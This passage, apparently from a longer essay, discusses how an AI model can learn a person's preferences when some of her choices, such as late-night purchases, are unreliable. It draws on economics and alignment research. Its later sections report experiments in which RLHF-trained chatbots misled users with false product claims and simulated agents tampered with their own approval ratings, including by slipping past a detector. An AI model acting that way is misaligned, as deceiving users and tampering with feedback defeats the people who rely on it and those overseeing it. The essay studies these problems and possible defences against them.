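In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) compared watching people with testing them. They modelled users who repeatedly choose among options and learn from the results, while an observer sees the choices but not the results. A diner who mistakes half of all bad meals for good ones will remember 70% of meals as good at a restaurant where only 40% are. That diner will return exactly as often as an unbiased diner would to a restaurant where 70% of meals are good. The researchers prove that no analysis of the choices can tell these two people apart. Classifiers trained on up to 800 simulated choices per user stayed at 50% accuracy.

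An observer who can change the results is better at detecting *confirmation bias*, the tendency to overlook evidence against what one already believes. If a favourite option keeps failing, an unbiased user soon abandons it, while a user with a strong confirmation bias barely registers the failures and keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row reliably separated the two types. A gentler version that let users choose freely took 27 rounds.

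But forced failures can't identify someone who overlooks some successes and sees every failure correctly, because this person reacts to failure as an unbiased user does. Biechy and colleagues also warn that 16 failures in a row would drive real users away, and they say researchers should never fabricate results. They recommend low-stakes tests that use real evidence and that people have agreed to. Even a successful test of this kind detects a distorted view of the facts, so it could miss Ana, who may see the coat and its price clearly at midnight.

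### What has to come from outside

The missing information can be very small. The two explanations in the trust table fit Ana's record equally well, but only one gives her late judgements less trust than her rested ones. Ana said only that her late judgements should count for less, and that is enough to show that she prefers saving. The assistant can reach the same conclusion by setting its trust in the late judgements to zero, so it doesn't have to invert them.

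Ana can report only the conditions she has noticed. Tasks with known answers can reveal some of the others. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of tennis, where researchers can assume the server wants to win, so they can infer the server's beliefs from how they play. An assistant could similarly ask Ana factual questions after a sales conversation. If she accepted more false claims than usual, it would have a reason to give less weight to the purchase she had just agreed to, even if she felt clear-headed. Like calibrating β on an assigned goal, this test wouldn't detect a change in what she wants.

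The other possibility is for the learner to accept a small number of judgements as sound and use them to check the rest. Hosseini and colleagues describe earlier work by Czempin and colleagues, who trained a model on judgements from raters of differing expertise and used trusted judgements to choose which version to keep. A few trusted judgements can be enough to establish the direction of a push. If Ana's match her values five times in six, the majority of any five will be right about 96% of the time. Measuring the size of a push takes far more, as the wide interval from her 20 judgements showed.

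The assistant needs a reason to trust the judgements in this subset that doesn't depend on which option they favour. Choosing judgements because they agree with one another would bring back the majority vote.

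## Should a distrusted choice be outweighed or struck out?

Now that Ana has said her late-night choices should count for less, her assistant could keep them and let her other preferences outweigh them, or it could strike them out and decide from the rest. Armstrong developed a version of the first method as part of a plan for giving an AI a particular person's values. Economists developed the second method to judge what is good for people whose choices contradict one another.

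### Partial preferences and their weights

Armstrong and Mindermann had proved that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone values, so Armstrong looked for preferences in people's thinking instead. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he says people use many small mental models, each covering a narrow part of the world. For example, someone planning a trip to the cinema imagines the film, themselves and a friend, and judges that the evening would be better with the friend than without. Armstrong calls this a *partial preference*, a comparison between situations that differ in one respect, with nearly everything else left out.

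Armstrong accepts that no natural fact requires him to count these judgements as preferences. He chooses to because people who lie about what they want usually know they are lying, since what they say differs from what they picture. Nobody can yet read these mental models directly from a brain, so a learner would have to infer them, for instance from answers to short hypothetical questions.

Armstrong gives each partial preference a *weight*, which represents how intensely the person holds it. This weight expresses how much something Ana wants should count once the assistant knows about it, whereas the reliability weight β expresses how much a choice reveals about what she wants. If Ana taps "buy" without looking, the assistant should lower β, because the tap is poor evidence. If she really does long for a coat at midnight, but would rather such longings influenced her life less, the assistant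 has understood her correctly and should lower the weight of the longing.

The assistant would then group similar partial preferences and extend each group to situations Ana has never considered. For example, a fear of being mugged might become a general dislike of violence and theft. Finally, it would put the groups on a common scale and add them by weight to get a reward function. Preferences about one's own identity, such as wanting to believe only what is true, combine differently, so that none of them loses too much.

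By default, the sum favours neither long-term nor short-term preferences. Armstrong gives the example of someone who wants to be thin and also wants a delicious piece of cake now. People often have a meta-preference that their long-term goals should count for more, and the method uses it to reduce the relative weight of the desire for cake without removing it. When someone's meta-preferences conflict, the method combines them before it changes any weights.

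### A worked example

Armstrong doesn't commit himself to a formula for changing the weights. A simple one would be:

adjusted weight = original weight × (1 − m)

Here m is the net strength of Ana's meta-preferences against a wish. It is 0 if she has no objection and 1 if she rejects the wish completely.

Suppose it is midnight and Ana has £200 to spend or save. Her preference for the security of savings has a weight of 4, her longing for a coat 6, and her preference for keeping warm 1. An option's score is the sum of these weights, each multiplied by how fully the option satisfies that preference. Saving all the money scores 4, and a new coat for £200 scores 6 + 1 = 7. A second-hand coat for £80 would leave her 60% of the money, satisfy 80% of the longing and be just as warm, so it scores 2.4 + 4.8 + 1 = 8.2.

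| Ana's meta-preferences | Weight of the longing | Save everything | New coat | Second-hand coat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 7 | 8.2 |
| Weak distrust of late-night longings (0.2) | 4.8 | 4 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Strong distrust (0.6) | 2.4 | 4 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| Strong distrust (0.6), but also a wish to be less hard on herself (0.3) | 4.2 | 4 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| Longing struck out | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3.4 |

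Without the second-hand coat, a weak meta-preference would leave the new coat ahead of saving, while a strong one would put saving ahead. The order changes when m reaches 0.5. Armstrong intends weak meta-preferences to lose sometimes. His example is a vague desire to live up to some formal standard of behaviour, which need not overrule a strong love for a particular person. Meta-preferences often sound more respectable than desires, but people don't always mean them. In Carrera's experiment, many gym members accepted both a contract for more visits and one for fewer. If meta-preferences always won, even a half-meant one would overrule a strong desire.

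The second-hand coat scores highest in every row except the last. The assistant will recommend it as long as Ana's longing keeps more than an eighth of its weight. If the assistant strikes out the longing, it will tell her to save everything, and she will miss an option that would have given her most of what she wants. Armstrong expects compromises like the second-hand coat to be common, because few preferences are direct opposites. He suggests that even an altruist with murderous tendencies could combine charity work with aggressive online games.

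This formula gives less protection against optimized stimuli. If a shop's app raises the longing from 6 to 15, the same strong meta-preference only brings it back to 6, and the new coat beats saving by 7 to 4. A percentage discount may be enough for Ana's ordinary tiredness, but because the weight depends on the longing's intensity, someone who can keep making the offer more tempting can overcome the discount.

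### Extreme situations and convincing arguments

Armstrong also gives less weight to preferences about extreme situations, however strongly people hold them. In the interview, he imagines a subspecies of humans bred to be slaves, who don't particularly enjoy slavery but strongly want it. People condemn slavery partly because it is almost always forced, and they expect people to enjoy what they want. Neither is true in this case, so their usual reactions are a poor guide. People also overestimate how long reaching a goal would satisfy them, because they forget that they would get used to it.

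He wants to avoid futures in which our moral categories break down, because he thinks they are more likely to bring a great loss than a great gain. This still allows dramatic change. He counts the world of *Star Trek* as an ordinary human one, since its characters face choices that today's viewers understand.

The designers impose this discount, and Ana may feel quite certain about situations she has never been in, so the discount counts as self-distrust only if she accepts the rule.

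Many meta-preferences apply only under some condition. *Conditional meta-preferences* gives the examples of wanting to adopt a philosophical position if someone offers a very convincing argument for it, and wanting to abandon a cause if pursuing it leads to disaster. These sound reasonable, but it would be dangerous for Ana to have a general wish to believe any long argument that convinces her. If the assistant could talk her into either of two opposite views about money, given an hour for each, following that wish would mean adopting whichever view the assistant chose to present. The assistant could even use false claims, which participants in Hackenburg's experiments rarely noticed.

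Armstrong suggests that this meta-preference might cancel itself out, because so many different theories can sound convincing, but he doesn't rely on that. He would accept a conditional meta-preference only if a short stream of information, unlikely to manipulate the person, could meet its condition. He would also give it more weight if it fits a consistent picture of who the person is or wants to be. A full explanation of how pensions work might rightly change Ana's mind, but the length limit would exclude it along with the sales talk.

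The fear of a siren world is harder to include. An ordinary meta-preference raises or lowers the weight of some other preference, as Ana's does with her midnight longings. Someone who fears a siren world is worried that a world could satisfy everything they thought to ask for and still be terrible, which isn't an objection to any particular preference. Armstrong says we could express this fear as a standard meta-preference, perhaps about what an AI playing devil's advocate could tell us, but that doing so would somewhat miss the point.

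Armstrong's argument about marketing worlds suggests why. If the fear becomes one more term in the sum, an AI that maximizes the sum will search for worlds that score well on that term too. He would rather keep such concerns outside the sum and use them as a few criteria for checking the finished result, which he considers it sensible to let a final judge reject. So although he generally prefers weighing distrusted choices to striking them out, he relies on something like a veto against the most dangerous stimuli.

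### What counts as a meta-preference?

The worked example treated m as something the assistant could measure. *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, a short talk by Charlie Steiner, shows why this is difficult. When we say that a smoker wants to quit, we might mean that they would take a pill that stopped them smoking, or that they feel and talk like someone who wants to quit. We might also mean that if they were training a very powerful AI, they would try to change its code so that it didn't count smoking among their real preferences. Steiner thinks these actions share a pattern but no common essence.

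These measures can also conflict. Ana might complain every week about shopping at night, refuse an app that blocks the shops, and still ask her assistant to ignore what she buys. Her complaints suggest a high m, but her refusal suggests a low one. Her request to the assistant is the best measure for a value learner, because it concerns what the learner should conclude and leaves Ana free to shop.

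Steiner also warns that acting on a meta-preference can change a person's later meta-preferences. He compares this to water flowing downhill. It may settle in a nearby lake, where the person is still recognisably themselves and perhaps more consistent, or run down the Mississippi to the ocean, where many different people would end up alike. Armstrong has a similar worry about *reflective equilibrium*, the state in which someone's preferences and meta-preferences all agree. People with very simple preferences reach it easily, so someone who reaches it may have little of their original self left. Armstrong therefore ties his method closely to the preferences someone starts with.

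Steiner's *Goodhart* argues that there is no single set of true values for an AI to find, and that it should instead model people the way they want to be modelled. A commenter suggested that people implicitly trust their own future preferences in strange situations. Steiner disagreed, saying he would not trust his own evaluations there, particularly if someone had chosen the situations to distort them. He would want an AI to recognise such situations and avoid them. Avoidance works only if some option is familiar, and the commenter replied that sometimes none is, especially if AI is inventing new technologies.

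### Unambiguous choice

Economists have traditionally judged what is better for someone by what that person chooses. This doesn't work when the choices conflict. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed relying on a person's choices where those choices agree and accepting that the rest is ambiguous.

Bernheim and Rangel distinguish the options from the *ancillary conditions*, features of a situation that may affect what someone chooses but that an outsider should ignore when judging what is good for them. Examples are the time of the decision, how the options are presented, and an arbitrary number mentioned beforehand. To decide whether a feature is ancillary, they ask whether it would change if somebody else chose on the person's behalf. A car's colour would stay the same, so it belongs to the option, while the circumstances of choosing would change and are therefore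 ancillary.

If Ana buys a coat at midnight to wear during the day, the hour is ancillary because it doesn't affect what the coat is worth to her. But if she picks a film at one in the morning to watch straight away, her tiredness is part of the experience and may be a good reason to pick something light. Bernheim and Rangel likewise treat hunger as a state that affects what an option is worth. The assistant therefore has a reason to apply her flag to the coat but not the film.

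They then define when one option is better than another:

x is better than y if the person never chooses y when x is also available

They call this the *unambiguous choice relation*, and it counts only situations that the analyst has kept. It can be informative even when people are inconsistent. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had one wanted $7.12 to give it up. If one person gave both answers, the relation would rank the mug above any amount below $3.12 and below any amount over $7.12, but would not rank it against the amounts in between.

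Bernheim and Rangel prove that the relation can never form a cycle. Suppose Ana never chose B when A was available, never chose C when B was available, and never chose A when C was available. Then she couldn't choose anything from a menu of all three. The proof requires the analyst to know what she would pick from that menu. A learner that collects only pairwise comparisons, as is usual in RLHF, has no such guarantee. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any rule that ranks more pairs of options than this relation does must sometimes rank an available option above the one the person chose.

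### Ana's record

With all 20 judgements included, the assistant can't rank saving and spending, because Ana has chosen each at least once. If it removes the 14 late judgements, 5 of the remaining 6 favour saving, but the one for spending still prevents a ranking, and would do so even if 100 rested judgements favoured saving.

Collecting more data can therefore make the relation less useful. If Ana taps the wrong button once in every 20 choices, the probability that a record contains no slips is 74% after 6 choices, 36% after 20, and less than 1% after 100. Bernheim and Rangel assume the analyst knows which options a person would be willing to choose in each situation. Ana's assistant has only a list of what she did, so it needs a model of error, such as the Boltzmann formula, to identify accidental choices before applying their rule.

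The advantage is that no one can reverse the result by collecting more judgements of the kind they want. If Ana has chosen saving at least once in a situation that counts, the assistant can't conclude that she prefers spending, even if a shop persuades her to buy a hundred things at midnight. Those purchases could reverse the ranking in a weighted sum, but here they can only prevent the assistant from ranking the two.

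Bernheim and Rangel doubt that the preponderance criterion, their name for following the majority of choices and ignoring the exceptions, can work in general. An analyst can count in different ways, and can change the totals by dividing one condition into several. A rare condition may also be the best one for judging. Both problems arise in Ana's case. All her judgements together favour spending by 12 to 8, but those she made when rested, the rarer condition, favour saving by 5 to 1.

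### Which choices can the assistant remove?

Bernheim and Rangel would exclude a situation from the evidence if the person misperceived the options. Suppose someone chooses one option after hearing a spoken description, and another when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, the first choice is the better guide. American visitors to Britain are sometimes injured because they look only left before stepping into the road. They know that traffic comes from the right, but aren't paying attention to it. On this account, a *mistake* is a choice in a suspect situation that conflicts with choices in sound ones.

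Evidence that a situation is suspect can come from brain research, psychology or a simple test of what the person knew. When the evidence is weak, Bernheim and Rangel suggest treating the situation as provisionally suspect, so that anyone who disagrees can check whether including it would change the conclusion.

Bernheim and Rangel would also accept Ana's word that she had overlooked or misunderstood something. But her remark may not meet this standard, because if she buys the coat knowing its price, her bank balance and her savings goal, she hasn't misperceived her options. Asking her which of her conflicting choices should count doesn't settle the matter for them either, because her answer is another choice made under particular conditions.

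Bernheim and Rangel's criterion handles deception better than temptation. The raters in Wen's experiment accepted wrong answers partly because the models had invented evidence, so the raters had misperceived what they were judging. A siren world also hides from the inspectors what they are choosing. But to use Ana's flag, the assistant needs another rule, one that lets her exclude choices she made with full information. Bernheim and Rangel's theory doesn't supply that rule, which rests on her authority over how the assistant interprets her.

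### Using a model of the frame

Striking out a choice also discards any information it contained. In work from 2008 that Infante and colleagues summarise, the economists Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein tried to keep that information. They describe a decision as a set of options and a *frame*, such as the order in which the options appear. In their model, a person's underlying preferences don't depend on the frame, but the frame triggers a rule of thumb that affects the choice. An analyst who knows how the rule works may be able to infer the preference from the choice.

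Suppose customers in a cafeteria tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter. Someone who takes cake from the front reveals little, but someone who reaches past the cake for an apple probably prefers the apple. Ana's three late decisions to save are informative for the same reason, as the push formula showed. Like that formula, this method gives the wrong answer if the analyst misjudges how the condition influences choices.

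Economists have also built models of particular frames. In one by Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, shoppers give too much weight to whichever features of a product stand out from the alternatives. With enough observed choices, the analyst can calculate the weight the shopper would give each feature without this distortion. This assumes that the undistorted weights reflect what the shopper really values.

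*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* identifies two assumptions an analyst can start from. One is that what is good for a person doesn't depend on the context, and the other is that the person's own choices are sovereign. Under the first, the assistant has to find one answer for Ana that holds at every hour, while under the second it could help her save in the morning and shop at night. Ana's flag doesn't fully fit either assumption, because it gives her authority over her choices but treats some of them as less authoritative than others.

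### Is there a rational agent inside?

Infante and colleagues object to what they call *preference purification*, the attempt to work out what someone would have chosen without errors of reasoning. They argue that it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Nobody has explained how this inner agent thinks, or why its preferences should be the same in every context.

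They imagine a man called Joe, who picks cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently in a cafeteria. SuperReasoner is just like Joe but has unlimited intelligence, information, attention and self-control. He knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him, but these facts may not determine which is better overall. If they don't, he makes no error by taking whichever is more prominent. Removing Joe's errors therefore might not uncover a preference that was there all along.

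Another of their examples is close to Ana's case. Workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. More of them picked unhealthy snacks if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungry, than if they chose just after lunch. The time of choosing seems a poor reason to want a different snack next week, but we can't tell from this whether the apple or the chocolate bar was the mistake.

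Thoma (2020) calls the critique powerful, but it doesn't apply to every kind of error. Infante and colleagues accept that people who pay more than necessary for identical electricity are mistaken. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose defence of purification they examine in detail, accepts that sound reasoning may leave some options unranked. They acknowledge in their reply to him, *On the Econ within* (2016), that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise.

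Bernheim and Rangel can answer part of the objection. They define welfare by what people choose and don't claim that the choices express some hidden goal, a position Bernheim has since restated. They also accept that some options will remain unranked. But Infante and colleagues think the objection returns once Bernheim and Rangel delete suspect choices. The objection has less force when they delete a choice because the room was dark than when they delete it because the person lacked self-control, since we don't need a theory of perfect reasoning to know that people can't read in the dark.

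Ana's flag offers another answer, because it applies her own standard. The assistant relies on what she said about her actual choices, not on what a flawless version of her would buy. The workers in the snack experiment made no such judgement about their choices, so an outsider who preferred the apple would have to make it for them. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification in a related way, by appealing to *structural rationality*, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. This doesn't require an inner agent, because it doesn't depend on how well some process inside the person reasons. Ana's midnight purchases conflict with her savings goal and her remark. But she could also remove the conflict by giving up the goal, so we still need her remark to know which should change.

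Armstrong avoids the objection by saying that he is constructing preferences rather than discovering them, and he aims for an adequate result instead of an ideal one. Infante and colleagues would allow something similar, which they call *regularisation*. An economist mapping unemployment may need to give everyone a single home address, although some people have two and others have none. The economist can assign addresses somewhat arbitrarily, as long as nobody claims that they were hidden facts about those people. Likewise, an assistant could treat an m of 0.6 as a workable summary of what Ana said, without claiming that the number exists in her mind.

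This answer is more honest, but it limits what the method's results can justify. The new coat would have beaten saving if the designers had chosen 0.4 instead of 0.6. If 0.4 was also a reasonable choice, the assistant can't tell Ana that saving was what she really wanted. Armstrong accepts that there are many reasonable ways to combine someone's preferences, and hopes that all of them would avoid disaster. He says that if a small change in the method could produce a disaster, something has gone wrong with the whole approach. The choice between 0.4 and 0.6 only affects whether Ana gets a coat, but an AI with power over much more would have to show that its conclusions hold across the whole range of reasonable choices.

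### When to weigh and when to strike

Weighing suits conditions that affect a person gradually and leave some useful information in her judgement. Ana's midnight longing is real, the second-hand coat satisfies most of it, and an assistant that ignored it would give worse advice. Weighing also gives an answer when judgements she trusts conflict, as they do in her rested record. It needs some limit on how far a persuader can raise a judgement's weight, and it shouldn't be used for options too unfamiliar for her preferences to apply.

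Striking out a choice is safer when somebody has engineered the judgement or Ana couldn't see what she was choosing. It works best if the assistant can recognise these conditions reliably and has other judgements of the same options. The assistant should keep the original record in case the flag turns out to cover sound judgements too.

The assistant can also combine the two methods by striking out the late judgements and weighing the rested ones. It can then be 98% sure that Ana prefers saving, which is enough to suggest a savings plan that she can ignore. The unambiguous choice relation is more appropriate before the assistant locks her money away for ten years, because a single rested choice against saving is then a good reason to check with her.

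If Ana shops only at night, striking out those choices leaves the assistant with none to learn from. Bernheim and Rangel discuss more extreme cases, such as severe dementia, in which nearly all of a person's choices are suspect. They suggest substituting the choices of similar people whose judgement is sound, and acknowledge that this is paternalistic. Ana will be rested in the morning, so the assistant can do better by asking her then.

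## Is it better to ask under good conditions than to correct afterwards?

If Ana's assistant asks about the coat at breakfast, it doesn't need to know how much asking late at night would have changed her answer. This is the main advantage of prevention, since the size of such an effect is hard to measure and a wrong estimate can reverse the conclusion. Researchers have proposed several ways to keep bad judgements out of the data. These methods guard against different conditions, and each has drawbacks.

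### Short questions

Questions can change what someone wants, especially in a long conversation. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong proposes limiting this by using first reactions. He defines a hypothetical as a short intervention, such as a friend's question or an email, that makes a person picture a situation and judge it. The learner considers only how the person would react if the hypothetical were the first intervention in a short period, such as a week, so the learner has little chance to steer their preferences.

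The question can still be about something new, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if somebody discovered a living tribe. Armstrong calls this a *one-step hypothetical*. It concerns what the person would think when they first encounter the problem, not what they would think if they were wiser.

In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, Armstrong (2019) imagines someone pricing a small violin. Over many hypothetical questions the average price is about 5.5, but it varies with the time of day and with whether the question mentions, accurately, that the violin is handmade. The learner could take the average, or it could use the person's meta-preferences to decide whether their morning or evening self is the better judge. In practice, it could ask only one or two questions before the person's attitude to the violin changed. At one question a week, it would need 20 weeks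 to get even five answers for each combination of two times of day and two descriptions.

Armstrong suggests filling the gap with patterns from other objects. If Ana values most things more highly in the evening, the assistant can adjust a single evening price downwards. But this is still correcting afterwards, and it needs a good estimate of how much the evening raises her valuations.

A reader asked whether such questions reveal a hidden preference or force a choice that the person then sticks to. Someone who has never thought about Neanderthals may have no opinion to report. The wording then affects which considerations come to mind, and the person may later find reasons for whatever answer they gave. Armstrong replied that the questions do a bit of both. He expected the answers to contradict one another, but thought the pattern of contradictions would be informative. He wasn't worried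 about people defending an arbitrary answer, because his learner would estimate most reactions without asking. Estimating Ana's reactions leaves her unchanged, but the assistant must already have a good model of her.

Another reader doubted that people's first answers are the sound ones, since their opinions usually improve when they think for longer. Keeping questions short makes it harder for a questioner to manipulate people, but it also prevents honest reflection. Short questions are therefore better suited to simple choices, such as between two coats, than to choices that need more thought, such as between two pensions.

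### Choosing the moment

*Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) tested a scheduler that assigns each labelling task to whoever is likely to do it best at that moment, based on their mood, tiredness and past accuracy. The annotators were simulated, in teams of 30. Their accuracy changed by 6% for each point their mood differed from its usual level on a ten-point scale. They lost 2% of their accuracy after 50 labels, and another 2% for every 20 labels after that. In a second version, each of these losses was 4%.

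Compared with a scheduler that used only past accuracy, the new scheduler obtained 36.78% more correct labels in the first version and 42.34% more in the second. The models trained on these labels improved much less, by 2.49% and 3.65% on average over five datasets. On the easiest dataset, the model was already more than 95% accurate after the first round, so better labels could help little.

The simulation was bound to favour the new scheduler, which had access to the rules for how the simulated annotators tired. The old one probably kept sending work to the same few people. Under the first version's rules, someone who has just labelled 200 items has lost about 16% of their accuracy. Mortágua had to choose these numbers because she found no measurements of how much fatigue harms labelling. The result shows that scheduling helps if fatigue is this harmful, but the evidence on real people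 doesn't establish whether it is.

Ana's assistant can't ask someone less tired instead, but it can wait until morning. Waiting does almost no harm if the question is about a savings goal, but it makes the question pointless if it's about a film she wants to watch at one in the morning. The assistant also has to know when she is tired. Mortágua suggests measuring pupil size and heart rate, which would be more objective than asking her but much more intrusive.

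### Judging after the consequences

When someone rates a shopping chatbot straight after talking to it, their rating partly reflects how much they expect to like what it recommended. If the chatbot praised a television, they expect to like it, so training on their ratings rewards the chatbot for raising expectations. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, proposes showing raters what happens next before they rate the chatbot.

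A user talks to the chatbot and decides whether to buy. A separate simulation then works out the result, for example whether the television has the screen the user needed, and the rater sees this before giving a score. The two kinds of rating estimate different things:

immediate rating: the value the person expects, given what they believe after the conversation

hindsight rating: the value the simulation predicts, given what the person then does

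The simulation can make mistakes about the television. But if its developers keep the conversation out of its input, those mistakes don't depend on anything the chatbot said, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

During training, a language model simulated the user, the rater and the outcomes. With ordinary RLHF, the simulated users became more satisfied as training went on, while the real value of their decisions fell below zero. One chatbot claimed that two televisions had an 8K screen when neither did.

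Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, who each had to find a product that met an assigned requirement. A purchase that failed the requirement scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

| | Ordinary RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
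| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally at the time, so their immediate satisfaction gave no warning that one of them was misleading them.

This is good evidence for hindsight when the outcome is a fact that a rater can check. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulations. A simulation could show Ana her bank balance at the end of the month, but could hardly show how much she will enjoy the coat. A chatbot could still be rewarded for harm that appears only after the simulation ends. Simulated hindsight, like a cooling-off period, doesn't help someone who still holds a false belief, but it doesn't require anyone to buy the wrong television first.

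### Asking about a different action

An assistant can also influence the rating itself, for instance by flattering Ana until she rates everything more highly. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to remove the reward for doing so. In ordinary training, the person rates the action the system has taken. In *decoupled approval*, the system draws two actions independently from the same set of probabilities, carries out one and asks the person to rate the other. The rating changes only how often the system will choose the rated action. Unlike Everitt's decoupled feedback, which moved the person to another situation, this method leaves the person where they are and changes only the action they rate.

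Suppose the assistant can either give Ana an honest comparison of two coats, which she would rate 6, or flatter her, which she would rate 4. Flattery also adds 5 points to whatever she rates next. The assistant currently does each half the time.

| Action asked about | Ana's real approval | Average rating in ordinary training | Average rating when decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest comparison | 6 | 6 | 8.5 |
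| Flattery | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |

In ordinary training, only flattery gets the extra 5 points, so it wins. When the action taken and the action asked about are drawn separately, the assistant has just flattered Ana half the time, whichever action it asks about. Both actions therefore gain 2.5 points on average, and the honest comparison keeps its lead of 2. Uesato and colleagues prove that this holds in general, because adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change the expected direction of training.

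The proof assumes that tampering shifts all ratings equally. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings, because some actions mainly raise their own ratings. A sales pitch, for example, makes Ana keener on the coat but not on everything else. If flattery added its 5 points only to ratings of flattery, it would average 6.5 against 6 for the honest comparison, so it would win despite the decoupling. But if the assistant flattered her only 10% of the time, flattery would average 4.5 and lose. In this example, decoupling works as long as the assistant starts out flattering her less than 40% of the time. Uesato and colleagues also suspect that the method still works if such actions are rare enough, but they haven't proved it.

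They tested the method in a three-dimensional virtual world where an agent collects apples. Each rating was stored as the distance between two blocks, so the agent could tamper with its feedback by pushing them. A standard agent tampered in 78% of episodes and scored 1.0, while an agent whose feedback was protected from tampering scored 14.8. When agents learned from approval of each single action, without planning ahead, tampering fell to 26% with one learning algorithm and 18% with another. Decoupling reduced these figures to 12% and 6%. The agent with protected feedback also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, presumably by accident.

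So most of the improvement came from judging one action at a time, and decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. A tampering detector did worse. The agent learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered in 84% of episodes.

In these experiments, a program supplied accurate approval, which a person may not be able to do. Ana would have to imagine the long-term consequences of an action that the assistant never took, and her rating would have to reflect them. RLHS is meant to spare people this kind of prediction. An assistant might combine the two methods by simulating the consequences of the action it asks about.

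### Showing evaluators small pieces

Some arguments might persuade anyone who reads them, so asking ten people instead of one wouldn't help. In *Universality and security amplification*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposes showing each evaluator too little for such an argument to persuade them. A group repeatedly divides a question into smaller parts, so no member has to consider anything as complex as the whole.

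Christiano assumes that any input capable of corrupting a careful person must have some minimum complexity. If the group can divide every question into pieces simpler than that, each piece is safe, and an attacker needs something more complicated to mislead the group. He measures complexity by how unlikely an input is to come up by chance:

complexity of Q = −log(probability that someone picking questions at random would pick Q)

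This makes the assumption partly testable. Ten people each writing a question every 30 seconds would produce about 2 million a year, and they would find harmful ones faster if they deliberately looked for them. Christiano would feel fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions contain no attack, but unsafe assuming the same of 10^30.

The drawback is that some abilities can't be split into smaller parts. If no translator is allowed to see a whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough division the group may only be able to recommend a dictionary. Ana's assistant could ask her separately whether she needs a warm coat, whether the price is fair and how much she wants to save this month, without showing her the shop's pitch. But she may need to see the whole coat to know whether she would love it.

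The research organisation Ought (2020) tried this with short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. Their combined verdicts distinguished some valid arguments from invalid ones, while a baseline that didn't break the arguments down was no better than chance. People can therefore do some useful evaluation in pieces. But Ought created the arguments itself, so the experiment is weak evidence about arguments that a capable AI has optimized.

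Critics of the approach object that someone who sees only a fragment may not notice that the whole is malicious. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* describes another danger, that one corrupted member of the group passes the attack on to others. In response, Christiano proposes restricting what evaluators can receive and then checking that nothing that remains can corrupt them. He has acknowledged elsewhere that his procedure for dividing questions can't work on its own. He also warns that a group could accidentally start a dangerous search by asking first what the user wants and then which behaviour would best achieve it.

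### Searching less

Armstrong proposes limiting the search that produces siren and marketing worlds. One method is *satisficing*, or settling for something good enough. The inspectors define an acceptable world as one they would call pretty cool, and the system picks at random from the worlds that qualify. Siren and marketing worlds qualify too, but Armstrong expects ordinary acceptable worlds to greatly outnumber them.

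Another method is *constrained search*, which takes the best of a limited number of worlds. A thousand random worlds are unlikely to include either a marketing world or a good one. Armstrong guesses that finding good ones would take at least a trillion, and a search that large could again include marketing worlds. He therefore prefers to consider only worlds that could result from real decisions. Twenty-five important yes-or-no decisions lead to 2^25 worlds, or about 33.6 million. Because the decisions matter, this set is much more likely to contain an acceptable world than the same number of random ones. The options must not include an AI that optimizes for the inspectors' approval.

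The safety of both methods depends on how rare marketing worlds are, which nobody knows. Suppose they are one in a billion and always outscore ordinary worlds. The best of a thousand random worlds then has a one-in-a-million chance of being a marketing world. That chance rises to about 3% for the best of 33.6 million worlds, and to almost 100% for the best of a trillion. With satisficing, the risk depends on the standard rather than on the number of worlds searched. If one ordinary world in a thousand is acceptable, a random acceptable world has a one-in-a-million chance of being a marketing world. If the inspectors raise the standard until only one ordinary world in a billion passes, the chance is one half.

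Commenters on Armstrong's post doubted that a lower standard helps. One agreed that the world the inspectors rate highest won't be the best one, but saw no reason why it should be worse than a random lower-rated world. If the inspectors' criteria are the best available estimate of what is good, the top-rated world is still the best choice. Armstrong replied that making a world seem good takes effort that could have gone into making it good. If people value apples but the criteria are based on the number of bananas, the world with the most bananas probably has no apples at all. Another commenter was horrified by the idea of responding to a wrong goal by pursuing it less effectively.

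The commenters are right that lowering the standard adds no information. If the criteria never measured hidden suffering, a world picked at random from those that meet them may contain a lot of it. Armstrong's reply works only when seeming good and being good compete for the same resources. Searching less therefore protects against choosing a world with an extreme score, but it doesn't improve the criteria.

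Ana's assistant could show her the first coat that meets her needs and budget, instead of the one out of ten thousand she would find hardest to resist, though she might miss a better coat. And if the shop has already tested thousands of offers and kept the five most tempting, even an offer picked at random from those five is an optimized stimulus.

### What good conditions leave untouched

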